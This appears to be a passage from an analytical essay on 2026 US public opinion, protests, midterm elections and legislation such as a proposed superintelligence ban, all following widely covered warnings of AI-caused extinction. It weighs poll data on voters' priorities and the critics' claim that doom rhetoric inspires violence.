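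Trump's dismissal of the warnings could have widened the partisan gap, since voters often follow a president they support. But it can't have created the gap, because Democrats were already more concerned in June, and in Annenberg's survey they were already more worried about their jobs. In 2023, though, YouGov had found conservatives slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. One plausible reason for the reversal is that liberals don't trust a Republican administration to keep AI under control. CBS News found in the spring that most Democrats doubted government policy on AI would work, while Republicans were divided.

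Shared concern that AI is moving too fast may be more useful for passing a law than agreement that it is dangerous. A Republican who dismisses talk of extinction but thinks development is too fast could still support mandatory testing.

### From concern to priority

Jain's poll of registered voters, from just before the summer, makes it possible to see how little the belief in extinction had to do with political priorities. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their two most important issues. Combining this with the 27% who thought extinction likely and the 6% who named AI as a top issue gives the full breakdown:

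| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Not likely, or unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of people who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity made AI a priority (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding could account for the whole difference. About two-thirds of the voters who prioritised AI did not expect it to cause extinction, and were presumably thinking of jobs, children or electricity prices.

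Jain goes too far in describing the quarter as people who think AI could end humanity "and don't care". Each voter could name only two issues, so someone struggling to pay rent may care about extinction and still rank it third. Some of the 27% may also have called extinction likely to express a general dislike of AI. But the result is evidence against the idea that coverage changes how people vote simply by convincing them of the danger.

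In an AP-NORC poll reported in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, eight in ten adults wanted the US government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. However, respondents did not have to rank these goals against inflation or health care, and people can call any number of things a priority when they don't have to choose between them.

#### Protest

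Americans passed on many messages, which is the easiest political action. Marching takes more effort. About 300 people joined a protest against AI in London in February 2026, but this was seven months before the surge in coverage, so the figure is mainly useful as a baseline. By comparison, the 1982 nuclear freeze rally in Central Park drew up to a million people.

The comparison is unfair to the AI campaigners, because the freeze rally came two years into an organised campaign with a proposal simple enough to put on a ballot, and Americans had been living with nuclear weapons for nearly four decades. But it does show that a frightened public can turn out in large numbers over extinction, so the subject alone doesn't explain a small crowd. Fiske's explanation for most people's inaction over nuclear war, that they doubted they could make a difference, would apply to AI as well.

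### The midterms and the superintelligence bill

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI was newly prominent in the campaign, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues had found similar themes more compelling than extinction.

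The news outlet Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is what we would expect from Jain's figures. The overall result certainly had other causes. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and YouGov was already reporting a Democratic advantage at the end of August, more than a week before Coxon resigned.

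Campaign spending is a little more suggestive. Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring safety rules did well. Voters may have liked candidates who promised to control AI. But campaign groups choose whom to support, and one that backs likely winners will have a good record whatever message it advertises. In a Democratic landslide, any group that mostly backed Democrats would look successful. To isolate the effect of the spending, an analyst would need to compare similar candidates in similar districts who did and did not receive the money.

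The election may matter more for what legislators do next. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Strong legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer, although it would still need Trump's signature. AI policy could therefore change a great deal even though few people based their vote on it. Legislators can respond to what voters say they want before it becomes voters' top concern, especially when 86% of the public is on one side.

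Some politicians did speak up while the story was fresh. Eight days after Coxon's post, Common Dreams quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, as wanting to "pump the brakes" until the country had rules, including mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Readers who wondered what to do about Coxon's warning now had a proposal to support. Coverage that at first describes only a danger may include remedies within days, as politicians and campaigners propose them.

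Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the month's most far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The sponsors had reportedly announced the bill before Coxon posted his warning, so the warning cannot have been the reason they wrote it, though it may have won the bill attention or supporters.

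The bill has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected that the bill would cover existing systems. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Coxon had singled out the same danger, but researchers had worried about it for decades, so the overlap is weak evidence of his influence.

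### The backlash

Some critics of the September coverage repeated older complaints that talk of doom is hype or distracts from present harms. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against a large distraction effect on individual readers, and the autumn polls and campaigns fit that result. Many people worried about jobs, electricity and schools during and after the surge, and candidates evidently did not think voters had forgotten these problems. Opinion polls can't settle whether the warnings are hype, because the public may be frightened with or without good reason.

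Some critics have made a more serious accusation, tying an attack on Sam Altman's home to alarming rhetoric about AI. This is almost the reverse of Pinker's worry that warnings make people give up. Someone who believes that a handful of executives are about to kill everyone could conclude that violence is justified. Billet and colleagues found that people who expect the end of the world soon are more willing to support extreme measures against global risks, although supporting martial law in a survey is very different from attacking a house.

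Research on average readers cannot confirm or rule out such an effect. If a warning reached 100 million people and moved one in 50 million to violence, it would lead to two attacks, but an experiment with 5,000 participants would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one such person. Investigators would have to study individual cases, and a suspect who had read warnings about AI might have turned violent without them.

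A proven link would be a reason for journalists to take care over how they describe the people involved, but it would not show that they should keep quiet about a real danger. A story that explains what a legislature could do about AI gives angry readers somewhere to direct their anger, unlike one that presents extinction as the personal choice of a few named executives, with no lawful way to stop them.
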